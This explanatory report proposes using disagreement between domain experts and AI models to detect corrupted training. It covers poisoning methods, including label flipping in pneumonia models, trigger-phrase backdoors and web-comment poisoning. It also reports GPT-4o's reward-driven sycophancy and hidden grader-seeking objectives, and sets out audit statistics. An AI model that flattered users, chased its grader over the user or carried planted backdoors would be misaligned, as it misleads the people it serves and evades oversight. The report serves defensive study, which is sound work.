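# Using disagreement between domain experts and AI models to detect corrupted training

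## How training is corrupted and why experts might notice

Training is corrupted when tampered data, wrong labels or a flawed reward signal make it go wrong, whether or not anyone intended it. The resulting model can pass its benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and still give answers that a specialist would reject. One proposed way to detect this is to have experts in the relevant field review the model's outputs, then look for a pattern in their disagreements with the model. Researchers have tried parts of this method, mostly in medicine, but rarely the whole of it.

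In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) simulated an attack on neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used a public research collection of 26,684 X-rays, each with a label recording whether the image showed the cloudy patches typical of the disease. Before training, they chose one group of patients by age, sex or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of that group's positive labels to "no finding", leaving the images unaltered. The resulting models missed more pneumonia in the chosen group, while overall performance held up. Patients under 20 were the easiest age group to harm, and the damage sometimes spread to neighbouring ages. When women were the target, the gap between women and men also appeared on X-rays from two other collections that were not used in training.

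Such a defect can go unnoticed because the overall miss rate is an average over all patients with pneumonia. If one group makes up 5% of those patients and the model's miss rate in that group rises from 20% to 80%, the overall rate rises by three percentage points. The same change in a group as large as all women would raise the overall rate much more, so "undetectable" in the paper's subtitle fits small groups best. Breaking the results down by age would reveal the gap, but only if the labels were correct. Kulkarni and colleagues also altered the labels in the validation set, the held-back data that developers use to check progress, so a developer who relied on those labels would count many of the misses as correct answers.

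### Sources of corruption

A model of this kind learns from pairs of an input and a label, which is the answer someone has recorded for that input. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels, and a wrong label affects those numbers in the same way as a right one. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents (pretraining). Developers then refine them on smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning). Many are then trained with a reward signal. The model writes several answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

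Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change what a model learns, and it may require no special access. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point to radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators, who all add to medical datasets as part of their jobs. In one of their scenarios, an insider corrupts a pneumonia model much as in the experiment above, though they describe the scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents".

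Attackers can corrupt a language model's training data by posting on the public web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. They simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of sampled pages had a comment section, 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to discard poor material. Together, these rates mean that planted comments would reach the training data from roughly 0.13% of pages, about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the training collection they used for comparison.

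Honest labelling errors can do the same damage as sabotage. Physicians disagree about X-rays, and hospitals often extract labels from written reports with automatic tools that make mistakes. Kulkarni and colleagues note that these errors also help hide an attack, since a few hundred altered labels look like the usual noise. A tool that misreads reports on children's X-rays could leave a model with the same defect as a saboteur who changes the labels on those X-rays. An expert who finds the defect will not know from the wrong answers alone which was responsible.

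A third source is a badly chosen reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models then in ChatGPT. The changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this tendency. The ratings were genuine, and the problem involved no mislabelling or tampering.

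The hardest source of corruption to identify is a hidden objective, a goal that the developers did not intend and that the model does not show. Training that rewards a model for satisfying a grader might produce a model that seeks the grader's approval and serves the user only when doing so also earns that approval. In an example on OpenAI's alignment blog, researchers instil in a model the belief that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop, and the model begins to write loops that way. The model may be pursuing the reward, it may have inferred that the user would like the same style, or the training may simply have made that style more prominent. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers make the grader's preferences conflict with those of another authority and see which the model follows. Ordinary review does not include such a conflict, and an expert who reads a correct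 answer has no reason to reject it, whatever produced it.

### Broad, local and triggered defects

For someone reading outputs, where a defect appears matters more than its source. A broad defect affects most inputs, a local defect affects one topic or group of cases, and a triggered defect affects only inputs that contain a particular feature, the trigger. The 2023 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly separates availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning.

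An expert will encounter a broad defect, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, in almost any handful of outputs. The expert may still not recognise it, since each flattering answer can seem merely friendly.

Whether an expert notices a local defect depends on which cases they see. A radiologist who reviews only adult cases will never see the model fail on children. Language models can have much narrower faults than that. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, implanted single false medical statements, for instance about which disease a drug treats, without changing the models' general performance. They edited the models' internal numbers directly rather than corrupting the training, but Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, got a comparable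 result through training examples. When asked about the care of breast cancer patients, their small clinical model would name the drug Mesna where Tylenol belonged, yet its answers scored much like a clean model's on automatic measures of text quality. An oncologist would presumably have noticed the wrong drug, though Das and colleagues did not test this.

A defect trained into one part of a model's behavior can also spread to other parts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 66.7% of all mentions of goblins but only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, so a reviewer reading responses at random would rarely have come across it. Yet during training the habit also grew in answers given without the personality, at nearly the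 same relative pace, and it appeared in a later model that never offered the personality. No evaluation had flagged the habit. Users and employees noticed it from the repeated mentions of goblins, and it took months to find the cause. The habit was mostly harmless and easy to spot once it became common, whereas a slightly wrong drug dose would be harmful and hard to spot even if it were common.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that causes a defect only when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model's answers are as good as a sound model's, so even a large group of skilled experts will not see the defect unless the trigger happens to occur in the material they review.

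### Why a larger dataset gives little protection

A few bad examples can create at least one kind of backdoor in a model, even when the training dataset is very large. The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models received more text, as is normal practice, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen fragments of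 words.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size: the models wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their proportion. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger; raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had minimal effect. This is probably because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned documents in their training text.

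Anthropic stresses that the behaviour planted in the main experiment was simple, and adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The experiment also covered only pretraining, whereas released models are trained further. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly eroded a backdoor.

Later work is mixed on whether planted behaviour survives clean training. Graf and colleagues planted a local defect, a preference for one company over a competitor, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex triggered behaviour that survived clean later training and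 left ordinary benchmark scores unchanged, but it was weak when they used only 2,500 documents. The number of documents needed is therefore not fixed at 250. Abtahi and colleagues treat 100 to 500 samples as enough across medical AI generally, whatever the size of the dataset, which goes well beyond what the gibberish experiment can support.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of corrupted data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to new images of those four digits, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to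 4 without the patch and trained again, the figure rose to 60.5%, and the classifier almost never called an image without the patch a 7.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't establish whether the wrong label goes with the digit or the patch. All of these low digits have a patch, so the classifier can associate the label with the digits and ignore the patch. Once it also sees the same digits with no patch and the right label, only the patch accounts for the difference. Clarke and colleagues found the effect in language models too, although a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. This is a problem for anyone who screens data in batches, because a suspicious batch may do nothing when tested alone and still create a backdoor when combined with the rest.

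### Experts as a partly independent check

If the size of the dataset offers little safety, and benchmarks can miss the defect or share its wrong labels, a check has to come from a source the corruption did not reach. Domain experts are a candidate. A radiologist learned to recognise pneumonia from teachers, textbooks and patients whose illness later became clear. Switching the labels in a data file doesn't change what the radiologist learned, so he or she should still see pneumonia in the children's X-rays where the model no longer reports it. The same should apply to a physician reading answers from a language model trained on medical misinformation, as the models were in the poisoning study by Alber and colleagues.

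The independence is only partial. Radiologists often supplied the labels, either directly or through the reports that automatic tools search, so a mistake common in the profession will appear in both the training data and the reviewer's judgment. Expert review will therefore probably catch tampering better than honest errors that the experts share.

The GPT-4o episode offers some practical support for the idea. Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. This is a single case, told in hindsight, of people noticing a fault that the evaluations and trial had not revealed. The testers were experienced model designers, not specialists in medicine or law, and OpenAI did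 not say how many earlier releases had also seemed odd to someone but turned out fine.

Abtahi and colleagues come closer to describing a procedure. For their pneumonia scenario, they propose running the current model alongside its earlier versions and sending radiologists the cases where the versions disagree about particular groups of patients. They project that such tampering would otherwise go unnoticed for six to twelve months, and they label the proposed defence "unvalidated".

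In an expert audit, the auditors would first establish the baseline disagreement, the rate and pattern of disagreement expected when nothing is wrong with the model. They would then draw an audit sample, in which each case has a known probability of selection, and have experts judge the cases. Where an expert and the model differ, the auditors would use other experts or later outcomes to determine which was right, a step called adjudication. If disagreement rises above the baseline or is concentrated in one group of cases, they would raise an alarm and try to trace the pattern to the examples, labels or reward that caused it.

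## What a disagreement proves and what it leaves open

If a radiologist reports pneumonia on an X-ray and a model reports none, one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the patient's condition. If both report pneumonia, they may both be right or both be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to check models that grade other models' outputs in place of a human reviewer. The same reasoning applies to an expert and a model, as long as each question has one right answer and both choose from the same fixed list of answers.

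### The no-knowledge alarm

A single disputed X-ray means little, since a good radiologist and a good model will sometimes differ. Auditors need to know whether the two differ more than competent judges could. A no-knowledge alarm can sometimes determine this without an answer key. The auditors first choose a required accuracy, such as each judge being right on more than half of the questions of each kind. They then count how often each judge gave each answer. For every possible mix of correct answers (ten yes-or-no questions allow eleven, from zero yeses to ten), they list the scores each judge could have achieved given those counts. If no mix allows every judge to meet the requirement, at least one judge has fallen short and the alarm goes off.

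*Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, a tutorial for Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, gives an example with ten abstract questions. They could be ten X-rays that each either show pneumonia or are clear. Suppose the radiologist finds pneumonia in two and the model finds it in eight. The radiologist can be right about at most two pneumonia cases, so to be right on more than half of them, there can be at most three. The model called only two X-rays clear, so by the same argument at most three can be clear. That accounts for at most six of the ten X-rays, so the alarm goes off because no answer key would make both the radiologist and the model right on more than half of each kind.

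If the model instead finds pneumonia in three X-rays, the alarm does not go off, because both judges could meet the requirement if three or fewer patients had the disease. But the radiologist's two patients and the model's three might all be different people, and the judges would then disagree on half of the X-rays. The basic alarm misses this because it uses only the totals. Corrada-Emmanuel also describes a stricter version that compares the judges question by question, which could detect two judges who disagree on every question but have the same totals.

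The alarm does go off on some real data. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) had three AI graders mark another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234, too wide a gap for both to meet the "more than half" requirement. The answer key shows that neither met it. Mistral Large caught only 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 23 of the 44 right ones. The third grader, Claude Haiku, met the requirement, but the alarm did not go off when the researchers paired it with Mistral Large. The alarm can therefore miss a poor judge paired with a competent one, which is the pairing in an expert audit of a corrupted model.

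Corrada-Emmanuel's 2025 paper applies the alarm to a comparison between people and a model. The human graders had created MT-Bench, a benchmark that includes paired chatbot answers, and the model was GPT-4. For each of 25 pairs, the humans and GPT-4 had each chosen the better answer or called a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the counts of these verdicts prove that at least one of the two sides was less than 50% accurate on at least one type of verdict.

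The published counts do not support this. The human authors preferred the first answer five times and the second ten times, and called ten ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. Suppose the first answer was better in seven pairs and the second in 13, with five ties. The human authors could then have been right on five, ten and five of these, and GPT-4 on four, 13 and three, so both could have been right on more than half of the pairs in each category. Because both graders could pass under this answer key, the alarm should not have gone off, and comparing them question by question does not change that. Both graders did fall short when Corrada-Emmanuel scored them against the majority votes of other human experts. The human authors matched the experts on one of the four pairs where the experts preferred the first answer, and GPT-4 matched them on one of the seven ties. The example is therefore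 better evidence that the alarm can miss failing graders than that it can prove a grader is failing.

Even a valid alarm does not show which judge is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare it to a smoke detector, which can signal a possible fire but cannot identify the cause. Auditors who already have good reason to trust their experts can take the alarm as a sign that the model is at fault, but that reason has to come from outside the calculation. The questions may also be at fault, if they have no single right answer. Pooling several people's ratings into one label creates a related problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that where the raters disagree, AI graders scored against the pooled label often seem to match or surpass humans.

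A requirement for each kind of answer makes little sense when experts accept or reject a model's written answers. For such cases, NTQR's *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations* suggests a requirement on the overall score. At least one judge is wrong in every disagreement, so the disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of the two judges' error rates. If an expert and a model are each required to be right at least 95% of the time, disagreement on more than 10% of the cases proves that at least one of them did not meet the requirement.

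### Estimating the model's error rate

Proof of this kind requires a lot of disagreement. With some assumptions about how the judges make mistakes, auditors can learn from smaller changes, though what they get is an estimate. On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement means that exactly one judge is wrong. Call the expert's error rate e and the model's error rate m. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely, the expected rate of disagreement is:

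e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)

The first term covers cases where only the expert is wrong, and the second covers cases where only the model is. With e at 10% and m at 8%, these come to 9.2% and 7.2%, for a total disagreement of 16.4%. If the model deteriorates and m rises to 12%, disagreement rises to 19.6%. The model's error rate has then grown by half, but disagreement has grown by only about a fifth because much of it came from the expert's mistakes. Before the model deteriorated, the expert was wrong in 56% of the disagreements, so counting every rejection as a model error would be a serious mistake, even with experts who are right nine times out of ten.

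Auditors who know the expert's error rate e can also use the formula to calculate the model's error rate from an observed disagreement rate d, as (d − e)/(1 − 2e). This result is only as accurate as their figure for e. If the experts become tired or less experienced reviewers join, and e rises from 10% to 13.8%, disagreement again reaches 19.6% with no change in the model. Adjudication would show whether the experts' errors or the model's had increased.

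Independence is a strong assumption, and the formula needs a stronger form of it than researchers usually assume. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, assume that errors are independent among questions with the same true answer. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that such errors may still not be independent across the whole test. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia. The radiologist misses 30% of those cases and wrongly reports pneumonia in 5% of the clear ones, while the model's figures are 24% and 4%. Their overall error rates are again 10% and 8%. But because both make errors more often on pneumonia cases than on clear X-rays, they are both wrong on 1.6% of X-rays instead of 0.8%, and they disagree on 14.8% instead of 16.4%.

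A more general formula accounts for error overlap, meaning cases that the expert and the model both get wrong. For yes-or-no questions, disagreement equals e + m − 2s, where e and m are the expert's and the model's error rates and s is the share of cases both get wrong. The formula subtracts s twice because shared errors count toward both error rates but produce no disagreement. The table shows how disagreement changes when the expert's error rate stays at 10% and the model's rises from 8% to 12%, depending on how many of the new errors the expert shares.

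| Situation | Model's error rate | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model deteriorates, errors independent | 8% | 0.8% | 16.4% |
| After, errors still independent | 12% | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| After, half of the new errors fall where the expert is also wrong | 12% | 2.8% | 16.4% |
| After, all of the new errors fall where the expert is also wrong | 12% | 4.8% | 12.4% |

In the third row, the model has become much worse but disagreement has not changed. In the last row, disagreement has fallen, which an auditor might see as an improvement. Tampering unrelated to the experts' own weaknesses should look more like the second row, while a mistake common in the profession should look more like the last.

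To find out which row they are in, auditors need to know the right answers for at least some cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals sort cases into four groups before they adopt a model: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. In their example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, so the two disagree in 14%. If the clinician's and model's errors were independent at the same overall rates, the two would disagree slightly more often, in 15.6% of cases, but both would be wrong in only 0.71%, about half as many. The example is hypothetical, but Amoei and colleagues cite evidence from breast screening that lesions hard for radiologists are also hard for AI.

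### What agreement is worth

Agreement proves nothing by logic alone, but it can still be evidence. Platanios, Poon and colleagues base their method in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) partly on the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree. If an expert and a model have independent error rates of 10% and 8%, they are right about 99% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question. Error overlap weakens this evidence too, and the figure falls below 95% in the last row of the table.

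AI graders' errors can overlap severely. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether the second followed from the first. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Some pairs are ambiguous, so the majority view may not always be right, but the overlap remained high on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

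An obvious way to settle a dispute between an expert and a model is to bring in more judges. Parisi and colleagues prove that, given enough questions, auditors can rank several judges from their answers alone if the judges' errors are independent. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, also estimate each judge's accuracy. But for three independent judges on yes-or-no questions, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues find that two solutions always fit the answers, the true one and a mirror image in which every right answer counts as wrong. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge that the judges are usually right. If the extra judges are AI models, Kohli's result suggests that they will add much less than their number implies. Models trained on the same poisoned web pages could even outvote the expert.

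### From an alarm to corrupted training

Even if adjudication confirms that the model is wrong more often than before, its training may still be sound. The hospital may be seeing more patients of a kind that was rare in the training data, or a new guideline may have changed the right answer since the developers collected that data. A model can also be weak at a task because the task is hard. If the training was corrupted, the cause may be something other than tampering.

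Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an alarm should change an auditor's mind. It needs three inputs, and the ones here are illustrative. Before the review, the auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that the model's training was corrupted (the prior). The review raises an alarm for 60% of corrupted models (its sensitivity) and for 5% of sound ones (its false alarm rate). Among 1,000 such models, 20 are corrupted, and 12 of those set off the alarm. The other 980 are sound, and 49 of those set it off too. Of the 61 alarms, 12 are genuine:

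(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.20

The alarm raises the chance of corruption from 2% to about 20%. That justifies a closer look, but about four out of five models that set off the alarm are uncorrupted.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every corrupted model. With perfect sensitivity and the same false alarm rate, the chance of corruption after an alarm would be 29%. If sensitivity stayed at 60% and the false alarm rate fell to 1%, the chance would be 55%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) similarly concluded that when break-ins to computer systems are rare, false alarms limit the usefulness of detection software more than missed attacks do.

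A second alarm, from an independent review with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, would raise the chance of corruption from about 20% to 75%. Having the same experts reread the same cases would not count as an independent review, since anything that misled them the first time would probably mislead them again. A review that raises no alarm lowers the chance of corruption from the initial 2% to about 0.9%, which is modest reassurance about a model that was probably sound anyway.

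All these figures are for corruption of any kind. If one in ten corrupted models had been deliberately tampered with, and the review caught tampering as often as honest errors, the chance of tampering after the first alarm would be only about 2%. Other evidence can change this estimate a lot. An auditor who knew that an outsider had gained access to the training data might start with a 10% chance of tampering instead of 0.2%, and the same alarm would then raise it to more than half.

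## Choosing the experts and measuring normal disagreement

To keep false alarms rare, auditors need to know how often experts reject the outputs of a sound model. They can measure this by having experts review an earlier version that the auditors have good reason to trust. But if that version was also corrupted, the auditors will record its defect as normal. As a safeguard, they can also have several experts answer the same cases independently and count how often their answers differ. This count doesn't involve a model, so a corrupted one cannot distort it. Both figures depend on who the experts are and how they work, so later reviews should keep these the same.

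### Who counts as an expert

A medical degree may not qualify a physician to judge cases outside their specialty. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes three physicians who compared ways of simulating a patient in 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, called the options "comparable" in 22 scenarios, most of them outside gastroenterology. When the researchers kept only the 19 scenarios in which the gastroenterologist stated a preference, agreement among the three rose sharply.

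*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), however, found that judging within one's own specialty made no detectable difference to disagreement in a much larger dataset. The dataset contains 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers to health questions met set criteria. But the test was weak, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had received, and they warn that they could have missed a real effect.

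Narrow specialists are harder to find than experts in the wider field, and colleagues from one department may make the same mistakes. It also makes sense to leave out anyone who labelled the training data, since the model may have learned that person's errors.

Auditors can let experts abstain on cases they can't judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked language models' short answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, with the option to abstain. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Abstaining keeps some guesses out of the data, but it removes verdicts mainly from hard cases, where experts would probably disagree most. The disagreement rate will then look too low unless auditors report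 abstentions beside it.

### How many experts judge each case

Assigning one expert to each case lets auditors cover the most cases, but they cannot tell an expert's mistake from a model's error. If a second expert disagrees with the first, the disagreement reveals the mistake but not which expert made it. In the HealthBench data, 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, so most disagreements were between one physician and another.

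Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians mark the answers to 200 shared questions, which gave a good measure of how much physicians differ. Two physicians marked the answers to each of another 3,600 questions. An audit could use the same design, with all the experts marking a small shared set to provide a baseline for normal disagreement and fewer experts marking each of the other questions.

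Replacing a strict reviewer with a lenient one may matter less than one would expect. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to consistent differences between physicians, and 82% to something specific to the case that their measures didn't explain. Part of that 82% may be inconsistency within a single physician. They cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice. Auditors could measure this inconsistency by slipping a few of each expert's old cases in among the new ones.

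### What experts see before they answer

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that answers questions from the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists from a group of four answered each question from the same records, without seeing each other's answers or any model output. Hiding the model's output protects against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of one's own judgment.

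Having experts answer independently takes longer and produces some disagreements that don't matter. In the myeloma study, 56 of the 143 adjudicated cases involved clinically interchangeable answers. Independent answering also works poorly for long written advice, because many different answers can be right. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study therefore marked the models' answers directly, with a reference answer on the screen. This probably raised agreement, but a mistake in the reference could have misled all ten physicians. As a compromise, experts could record their own answer on the main point, such as the diagnosis or the dose, before reading the model's answer and accepting or rejecting it.

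Auditors also have to decide whether experts should know which model they are judging. A reviewer who knows that a new version is under suspicion may look harder for faults, and this alone could raise the rejection rate. If auditors mix outputs from the old and new versions in one unlabelled batch, tired or unusually strict reviewers will affect both versions' rejection rates alike. But a reviewer who knows what defect to look for may be more likely to find it, so hiding the version works better for measuring a rejection rate than for finding a particular fault.

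Blinding experts to which model wrote an answer does not make up for asking them the wrong question. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), more than 700 clinicians made 26,804 blinded choices between pairs of answers, but their preferences were a poor guide to how clinicians rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Auditors should ask experts whether an answer is wrong and what harm it could do, since a corrupted model might still write the more appealing answer.

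### How to settle disputes

In the myeloma study, a senior haematologist read both oncologists' answers side by side, then chose one or wrote a third. A single adjudicator applies one standard throughout, but that person's errors end up in the answer key. The same haematologist later reviewed the system's 115 answers that differed from the key, and found that the system was right and the key wrong in 11 of them. The haematologist knew that these answers came from the system. Hiding which answer is the model's would be safer in an audit.

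Philipp and colleagues used a vote to settle undecided answers. When two physicians left any answer to a question undecided, a tenth physician marked all the answers to that question, which settled 92% of the undecided ones. The physicians didn't discuss the cases, so their votes stayed independent, but a mistake shared by two of them would still decide the result.

When experts discuss their judgments, they can correct misreadings that a vote would count. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, it matched 49% of the time. Agreement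 rose only for judgments the researcher reported strong confidence in, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

The transcripts help explain the limited benefit. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. In 23% the researchers expected different results from a technique, and in 21% they differed on how to weigh qualities such as importance and novelty. An audit that uses discussion should also keep the original verdicts, because the revised ones are no longer independent.

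### Cohen's kappa

Two experts who both usually answer yes will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts agree on 80% of cases and each answers yes 70% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would say no in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. This puts the experts' agreement about halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1).

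Kappa falls when one answer dominates, even if the judges' accuracy stays the same. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors agree on 82% of cases. If half the true answers are yes, their kappa is 0.64, but if 95% are yes, it is 0.25. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) makes the same point but gives a kappa of −0.05, which is too low because the paper treats the judges' 90% accuracy as their rate of agreement.

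The effect appears in real reviews. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that was usually wrong, and on 83% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66). Corruption that makes more of a model's answers wrong could likewise shift kappa even if the experts judge answers as they did before, so auditors should also record raw agreement and the share of each verdict.

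### Estimating each expert's error rate

Kappa measures how much two judges agree, but it can't be used to determine which of them is more accurate. To calculate a model's error rate from its disagreements with an expert, auditors need the expert's error rate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate such rates when nobody knows the true answers, provided several judges have answered the same questions.

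The calculation usually starts by treating the majority answer as correct. It then counts how often each judge disagrees with that answer, separately for each kind of case, so that a radiologist gets one error rate for missing pneumonia and another for reporting it falsely. It uses these rates to estimate the probability of each answer in every case, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. It then updates the error rates using those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

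The result can overrule a majority. An example from Passonneau and Carpenter works as follows if the judges are radiologists and 20% of patients have pneumonia:

| Radiologist | Reports pneumonia when present | Reports pneumonia when absent | Verdict on this X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Pneumonia |
| B | 65% | 30% | Pneumonia |
| C | 90% | 20% | Clear |

If the patient has pneumonia, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or about 4.9%. If the patient doesn't, the chance is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 9.6%. Pneumonia is also the rarer condition, and taking that into account, its probability is only 11%, even though two of the three verdicts favor it.

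The method needs at least three judges for yes-or-no questions. Two judges can give four combinations of answers, but the shares of these add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. There are five unknowns, which are how common yes is and two error rates for each judge. Three judges give seven independent shares for seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three judges are enough if each judge's answers carry some information about the truth and the judges' errors are independent among questions with the same true answer. The auditors must also assume that the judges are usually right, to rule out the solution in which yes and no are swapped.

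The method's weak point is its assumption that experts err independently, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case with three judges in which a calculation that assumes independence assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct error rate for each judge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with language models, where the method's estimated upper limit on how often two models agree on a false claim can be lower than the measured rate. If radiologists in an audit shared a blind spot, they would look accurate, and a model that correctly disagreed with them would look faulty. Auditors therefore still need some cases where the outcome is known,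 for example from a later biopsy.

The method also assumes that each case has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes the method as appropriate when disagreement comes from error, but poorly suited to disagreement worth preserving. Cases that adjudicators find ambiguous should be left out of the calculation and counted separately.

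### Published baselines

Published rates vary widely with the task and with what the researchers count as disagreement.

| Study | Task | Experts per case | Disagreement between experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and colleagues | Answer questions from myeloma records | 2 | 13.6%, counting only errors and different clinical conclusions | 0.57 to 0.69, by difficulty |
| Philipp and colleagues | Mark short exam answers right or wrong | 10 | 15.9% | 0.61 |
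| Borgohain and Mariathas | Decide whether a chatbot answer meets a criterion | Usually 2 | 22.5% | Not given |
| Baig and colleagues | Prefer one research proposal to another | 4 | 47% at first, 23% on selected pairs | Not given |

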